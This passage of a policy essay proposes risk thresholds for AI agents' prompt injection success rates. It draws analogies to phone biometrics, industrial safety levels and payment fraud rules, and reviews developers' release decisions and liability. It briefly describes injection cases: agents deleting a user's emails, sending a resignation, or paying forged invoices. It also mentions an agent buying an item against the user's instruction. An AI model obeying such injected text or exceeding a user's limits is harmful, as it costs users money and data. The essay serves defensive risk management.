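Mohan said 7% was a reasonable starting point because most fingerprint sensors scored about that at the time, and that Google might lower it as sensors improved. The figure wasn't based on an estimate of what thefts would cost. Eight years later it is still 7%. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* wanted something closer to 1% for the top class. Regulators could set a limit for agents the same way, at whatever good models currently achieve. Developers could easily meet that limit, but an owner still wouldn't know whether the agent was safe enough for their bank account.

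The test method is more useful than the number. Testers following Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* first look for the sensor's weakest point. For face unlock, they might cut out a photo of the owner, bend it at the cheeks, move it around the phone in steps of ten degrees and change the lighting. They then measure how often the phone unlocks with the photo in the most reliable position, using at least ten people and ten attempts per person. Phone makers also need independent laboratories to measure this rate, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*.

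Testers can use a fake only if it would pass with the phone's fake detection switched off. Otherwise, a clumsy fake would fail on every phone and make weak detection look strong. Injection tests would benefit from the same rule, with testers using only attacks that hijack an undefended agent.

Even so, the minimum test is so small that seven successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. Android recommends aiming for a margin of five percentage points, which takes 385 attempts per person and about 32 hours with ten people. A phone that scores 7% in that longer test could still have a true rate of 12%, which belongs in Class 2. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 800 hours. Testing software takes much less labor, so a rule for agents could require more precision.

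Android's limits also rely heavily on averages. Fakes may fool a Class 3 sensor at most 7% of the time overall, but a single kind of fake may succeed up to 40% of the time. Android strongly recommends a limit of 7% for each kind but doesn't require it. An agent's limit should apply to the most successful known attack against it.

A 7% success rate would be far too high for an agent that can empty an account. It is tolerable for a phone because a thief needs both the phone and a copy of its owner's finger or face, and the effort opens only that one phone. The phone must also require the PIN after at most twenty failed attempts. If each of twenty attempts had an independent 7% chance of success, the thief would still get in 77% of the time, but a fake that has failed once will often keep failing.

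An attacker who puts an injection on a popular web page needs no such preparation for each victim. The nearest equivalent for phones would be a pattern that unlocks many people's devices, which Android's tests do not yet cover. The classes also depend on laboratory results, so a wave of real thefts wouldn't automatically move a sensor to a lower class. Android's rule that a weaker result against attackers means fewer permissions is still worth copying.

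### From a burst tank to one failure in a hundred

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each with a range of permitted failure rates. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the ranges from the current edition:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
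|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a new edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the new edition's first part closed on November 13, 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

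Lundteigen shows how an engineer gets from a hazard to a level. A tank separates gas from liquid, and about once a year a valve on its outlet closes unexpectedly. The pressure then rises, and the tank could explode. Suppose the plant's owner will tolerate excess pressure once in 1,000 years. The safeguards together must then make the event 1,000 times rarer:

once a year ÷ once in 1,000 years = 1,000

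A mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten makes an accident ten times rarer. The electronic shutdown system has to make it another 100 times rarer, so it may fail at most one time in 100. That limit is on the border between safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2, and the engineer chooses the stricter level, SIL 2.

This is the same arithmetic as the tolerable attack success rate, with valve faults in place of attacks. In the running example, an owner who could lose $2,000 per attack needed the agent and its gate to fail against at most 0.5% of attacks, which is within SIL 2. At $1 million per attack, the limit was 0.001%, the strictest edge of SIL 4. Only the size of the numbers is comparable, because an agent that meets 100 attacks a year would officially fall under the hourly limits. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider a system that reliable unrealistic to build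 and operate, and engineers normally redesign a plant that would require more than SIL 4. An owner who calculates a limit of 0.001% for an agent should likewise redesign the payment process before looking for a better model.

Safety engineers also limit how reliable they assume people to be. The UK safety regulator, HSE, assumes that an operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant may claim a failure rate of one in 100 at best. HSE wants a simple written response for each safety alarm, and it advises plants not to sound alarms for matters that don't deserve attention. Few permission prompts meet that standard, and Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. An owner who assumes that an employee will catch 90% of bad payments is assuming that the employee is as reliable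 as a trained plant operator.

The engineer in Lundteigen's example can multiply the two failure rates because the safeguards are independent. A software fault that disables the electronic system leaves the mechanical relief valve working. HSE asks for this kind of separation through different technologies, manufacturers or software. For an agent, a spending cap at the bank is much more like the relief valve than a second language model is.

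The comparison is weakest on the cause of failure. Valves wear out at rates that engineers can estimate from experience, whereas an attacker searches for an input that defeats the safety system. An injection is more like a design fault, which causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Lundteigen warns that the failure probabilities don't capture every type of failure. The standard deals with design faults mainly by requiring stricter development and checking at higher SILs, so even in safety engineering a SIL is partly a judgement about how carefully people worked.

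An explosion also has no loss cap, and nobody can wait 1,000 years to see whether the estimate was right. Plants make up for the slow feedback by regularly testing their safety systems, recording faults and recalculating failure rates. An agent's owner could do the same by regularly sending it harmless injections, such as an invoice that redirects one cent to an account the owner controls, and recording how often it pays.

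### A spending limit that an agent has to earn

Suppose a company runs payment agents for several thousand small businesses. In a typical quarter, the agents make 400,000 payments to new accounts without asking anyone, worth €20 million in total. The company adopts the European ceilings for credit transfers but applies them only to these unreviewed payments.

| Largest payment without approval | Highest loss rate | Losses allowed per quarter |
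|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.015% | €3,000 |
| €250 | 0.01% | €2,000 |
| €500 | 0.005% | €1,000 |

A new agent has no record, so it starts with a much smaller allowance, which could be taken from the European rules. Whatever its fraud rate, a provider may skip the check for a remote payment of up to €30, as long as earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The agent could start with the €30 and €100 limits and ask a person about everything else. Meanwhile, the company counts every fraudulent payment the agent proposes, including those a person stops, because stopping one doesn't make the agent less likely to propose another. Recovered fraud also counts under the European rules, apparently for a similar reason.

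Suppose that after the agents have been running for some time, losses come to €1,600 a quarter, or 0.008%. The company sets the limit at €250. If losses then fall to €900 a quarter, or 0.0045%, the company can raise the limit to €500.

The company shouldn't raise the limit after a single good quarter, because at €500 the quarterly allowance covers only two thefts. If the agents' true loss rate were twice the ceiling, they would average four such thefts a quarter, but about 24% of quarters would still have two or fewer. Requiring two good quarters in a row cuts the chance of wrongly raising the limit to about 6%.

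Suppose a thief finds an invoice that hijacks all of these agents and sends it to 2,000 businesses. At €500 each, the thief could take €1 million in a day. A provider under the European rules would have to report the problem at once but could keep its exemption until it had been over the ceiling for two quarters. An agent's limit should instead fall immediately and recover slowly. The company should withdraw the €500 limit as soon as losses pass €1,000, which would happen at the third theft.

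But the other payments may already have gone out by the time three customers have complained. The company can reduce this risk by capping the total that all its agents can pay to any one new account without approval, say at €1,000 a day. The thief would then need 1,000 accounts to collect the €1 million in a day, and if Herley is right about money mules, accounts that can receive stolen money are harder to find than victims. A genuine supplier that gains many customers at once would only cause a few extra requests for approval.

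A good record doesn't show how well the model would resist an attack that nobody has tried yet, so the limit should also depend on tests by new attackers who look for the weakest point, as Android's testers do. The company would repeat these tests before every increase and after every change to the model or its safeguards, and would use the lower of the limits supported by the record and the tests. If the record supports €500 but a tester finds an invoice that gets a payment through 30% of the time, the limit should go back to €30 that day, even if no customer has lost anything.

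A rule like this can work for payments because the company usually learns of its losses and can count them. It would be much less reliable for disclosures. A company may never learn that an agent leaked its customer list, so a year without a reported leak is poor evidence that none occurred. Permission to send such data to outsiders should therefore depend on a fixed gate, however good the agent's record looks.

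## Who decides that the evidence is enough, and who bears the loss

Nobody requires AI developers to tie an agent's powers to its record in this way. Each developer decides for itself when an agent is robust enough to release and which actions it may take without asking. If the agent pays the wrong person, the user will probably bear the loss. The developer has commercial reasons to prevent attacks, but it doesn't bear all the losses from a limit that is too loose.

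### From 1,000 testers to every paid plan

The best-documented release decision is Anthropic's preview of its browser agent for 1,000 subscribers, which *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced in August 2025. Anthropic had tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in a mode where it acted without asking for approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time at first and 11.2% after Anthropic added safeguards. In one attack that succeeded before the safeguards were added, the agent deleted the user's emails after reading a message, seemingly from the user's employer, that requested a mailbox clean-up and said no further confirmation was needed.

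Anthropic went ahead with the preview but limited what a successful attack could reach. It blocked the agent from financial sites, had it ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and looked for testers without sensitive or safety-critical setups. Willison still considered 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine when such a release would be a good idea without fully reliable protection. The figure came from a mode that Anthropic didn't recommend, and a small trial can reveal attacks that laboratory testing misses. But the testers were using their own browsers, so a successful attack could have leaked or deleted their real data.

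Before a wider release, Anthropic wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero", though it didn't say how close. In November 2025 it opened the Claude in Chrome extension to everyone on its Max plan. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* says better robustness informed this decision, but warns that a 1% attack success rate is still a "meaningful risk". The extension now comes with every paid plan, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* puts the rate below 0.08%.

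| Release | Available to | Published attack success rate | Largest tolerable loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% | $89 |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | About 1% | About $1,000 |
| Current | All paid plans | Below 0.08% | At least $12,500 |

The last column applies the earlier formula to an owner who faces 100 attacks a year and accepts $1,000 in yearly losses. For that owner, the preview suited an agent that could lose no more than $89 per successful attack. The current rate would allow a loss of about $12,500 per successful attack, if real attackers did no better than Anthropic's tests. They might do much better, because those tests combine techniques that Anthropic already knows. The tests also changed between releases, so the figures don't show that the agent became 140 times safer.

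As the published rate fell, Anthropic relaxed the restrictions. The agent can now open financial sites, which were originally blocked, if the user gives permission. By default, it also carries out lower-risk actions in the browser's side panel without asking. Anthropic still strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts, and it holds users responsible for whatever the agent buys or sends. A user who ignores the advice therefore takes on a risk that the block had removed.

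### Safer than the average user

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The study with paid testers suggested that it was much safer. This relative standard is a sensible way to choose between two safeguards for an agent that people already use, but it can't show that either is good enough for a production database. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

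The change began on August 14, 2026, with individual and team plans. Large companies, and developers using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, had to switch auto mode on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review it. This order is defensible because a mistake in one person's project usually does less damage than one in a large company's systems. But the customers best able to assess the evidence were the ones given time to do it, while most individuals got only a notice in the product.

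In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The evidence it had published covered only Claude Code, though Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. An agent that handles email and documents faces different attacks from one that writes code, and its users rarely have version control to undo its mistakes. These users would need separate test results for office work to know whether the new default suits them.

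### Releasing first and repairing later

OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to systems for detecting and blocking attacks quickly, a watch mode for sensitive sites, and a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's accounts. Users soon posted examples of successful prompt injections, including one that used hidden "copy to clipboard" actions.

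Two months later, OpenAI's own automated attacker found a new class of injections. In an example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a malicious email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

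The post gives no attack success rate from before or after the repair, so outsiders couldn't tell how vulnerable Atlas had been or how much the new model helped. OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and tells users to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. Users who can't accept the remaining risk can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI extended from business customers to personal accounts in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting disables or limits the agent and live web access, among other features.

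Google measures attack success rates for Chrome's agent, but its account of the safeguards doesn't include them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that engineers use the rates to see whether a change has made the agent stronger or weaker. They prioritize attacks that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or leaking passwords. Google also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for reporting serious breaches.

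One of Chrome's safeguards is to keep separate lists of the sites an agent may only read and those where it may also act, but at that point the first version tracked only the second list. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns users that the agent may complete a purchase without permission. The warning is honest, but it does little to help them decide whether to let the agent use a shopping site that has their card details.

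### A numerical limit that didn't last

None of these companies said in advance what attack success rate would stop a release, and no other major developer appears to have done so for agents. The closest example is xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. The framework discussed prompt injection but set no limit for it.

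xAI seems to have applied the second condition loosely. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that its coding model's results on the honesty test raised no serious concerns, because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for coding models. The post calls the limits "near-meaningless", which seems fair for a rule that would allow a model to lie 49% of the time. xAI's revision of December 2025 kept both numbers. xAI's framework of June 2026 drops them and promises to release a model only if the company judges the risks acceptable.

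A limit fixed in advance stops a developer from deciding what is good enough after it has seen the results. The limit has to specify the test and the attacker as well as the number, because otherwise a developer could meet it by choosing an easier test. xAI's newer approach lets the company consider attacks that no benchmark contains, but outsiders can't check how it reached its judgement. A developer could combine the two by treating the number as a minimum requirement and still holding back a model that meets it if testers find a worse attack.

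### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act has rules on robustness and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that pays a company's invoices is probably not one of them.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. That description fits prompt injection well. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, but it tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of applying these provisions and is intended to inform the people who write the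 standards. If a maximum is ever set, it will probably be in one of those standards.

Article 14, as reproduced by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activemind.legal, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't specify what share of dangerous actions the overseers must catch. The powers it lists also suit some agents poorly, because stopping an agent that makes payments prevents further payments but doesn't recover money already sent.

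Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers, the companies that supply the systems, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Hossain and colleagues' experiment with different permission prompts supports the point about design.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers replace the models inside agents every few months, so this exemption is likely to cover few agents for long.

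### Guidance without a pass mark

Official guidance on agents covers how to test them more than what result is good enough. In the United States, that guidance comes from the national standards institute, NIST, whose *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* sets no threshold for an acceptable result. In its experiments, attacks that red teamers developed in a simulated office also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments, which gives owners a reason not to count on attackers being unfamiliar with their systems.

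David C's advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also leaves each owner to decide how much risk to tolerate, usually with figures the developer chose to publish.

Anthropic has complained that there is no rigorous, standardized way to compare how well agents resist injection, and that nobody independently verifies companies' own tests. It wants NIST and industry groups to maintain shared benchmarks. Gray Swan's public tracker already does part of this. A shared benchmark would make a common limit possible, but someone would still have to decide what score an agent needs before it can take a given action.

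### The shirt nobody wanted to buy

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three can be accurate without linking the charge to the user's task.

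The gap arises because permission to use an account often lasts much longer than one task. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and the access token (the data that proves permission) still works at the checkout. The retailer sees a valid token but doesn't see the user's instruction not to buy the item.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this with signed payment mandates. A mandate can cover one purchase or set the conditions for a later one. The resulting records can show what information each participant received. Luitel describes what a full chain of evidence would need. Before the agent starts, the user would approve a structured version of the request, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The agent company would then sign a record that ties together the account, the agent and the task. Software would check each action against the limits, and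 anyone investigating a dispute could detect later changes to the records.

With such a chain, the user could prove that buying the shirt broke the agreed limits. This would be progress, but it wouldn't settle who refunds the money. The retailer sold the shirt in good faith, and the agent company's terms may make the user responsible for purchases.

A record helps even less when the agent stays within its limits. If the agent pays a forged invoice and the mandate doesn't name the genuine account, every signature can be valid and the thief still gets paid. The record might even hurt the user's case, because it shows they authorised a payment of that size for that purpose.

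Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user has delegated authority to an agent. As Luitel points out, the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

### Who pays for the agent's mistake?

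At present, the user usually bears the loss. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an agent to a person who borrows a credit card and buys the wrong thing. The bank regards the purchase as authorised because the customer handed over the card. Kiplinger's main source is Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag and has an interest in stricter identity checks, so the article is limited evidence of what every bank does. It names American Express as the only card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

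US consumer law is similar. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, generally doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule was written for people, and it's unclear how it applies when an attacker steers a software agent, because the user gave access to the agent but not to the attacker.

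*Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that six major banks expected new fraud, privacy and payment risks as agents do more of people's shopping. Banks have their own interest in the matter, since they handle the disputes and could have to pay if courts or lawmakers decide that a hijacked agent's payment was unauthorised.

Until the law is clearer, Painter suggests giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. An ordinary customer can set this up without a developer's help, and it caps the loss whoever turns out to be liable.

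### Should whoever bears the loss set the limit?

If the user pays for the agent's mistakes, it seems natural to let the user decide how much risk to take. The user knows what is in the account and how much the agent's help is worth. This works well for someone who gives an agent $200 in a separate account, because they know they can lose at most $200 even if they don't know how often attacks succeed.

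The argument is weaker for an agent with access to a company's main account. The owner needs to know how often attacks succeed, and the developer knows far more about that. The developer can also improve the model and its built-in gate, which the owner can't. But the developer gains when the agent interrupts people less. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, which benefits those customers and is also a good reason to buy the product.

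Alternatively, whoever sets the limit could bear the loss. Current EU payment law does something like this. If a payment provider doesn't require strong customer authentication, the customer generally doesn't bear the loss from an unauthorised payment. Under a similar rule for agents, a developer that made automatic approval the default would refund hijacked payments up to a set amount. An owner who raised the agent's spending limit against the developer's advice would bear any loss above that amount.

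Neither version works by itself when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose an agent leaks a company's customer list, costing the company $2,000 in staff time and its customers $48,000 in fraud. With 100 attacks a year and an annual loss limit of $1,000, a company that counts only its own loss will tolerate an attack success rate of 0.5%. Counting the whole $50,000 lowers the limit to 0.02%, which is 25 times stricter. The customers had no say and may not know that the company uses an agent.

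Liability can correct this if the customers recover their money from the company, but they first have to learn of the leak and trace it. If they recover only a tenth of their losses on average, the company expects to pay $6,800 per leak and will tolerate a rate of about 0.15%, which is still seven times too high. Messages are particularly hard to trace. Someone whose private email reaches a stranger through a colleague's agent may never find out, let alone prove which agent sent it.

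A company also can't lose more than it has. If it's worth $500,000 and its agent could cause $5 million of harm, it would go bankrupt before it had paid everyone, so it has little financial reason to care about the last $4.5 million. Compulsory insurance could cover the difference, and an insurer would want to see attack tests and spending caps before it sold a policy. But policyholders whose agents share a model may all claim at once, so an insurer would have to limit its total exposure to each model. That would leave some victims of the most damaging attacks unpaid.

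Money can't repair some harms, such as a leak of patients' medical histories, so the owner's or an insurer's willingness to pay is a poor guide to how often such a leak is acceptable. Someone who answers to the patients, most plausibly a regulator, has to set that limit before the agent gets access to the records.
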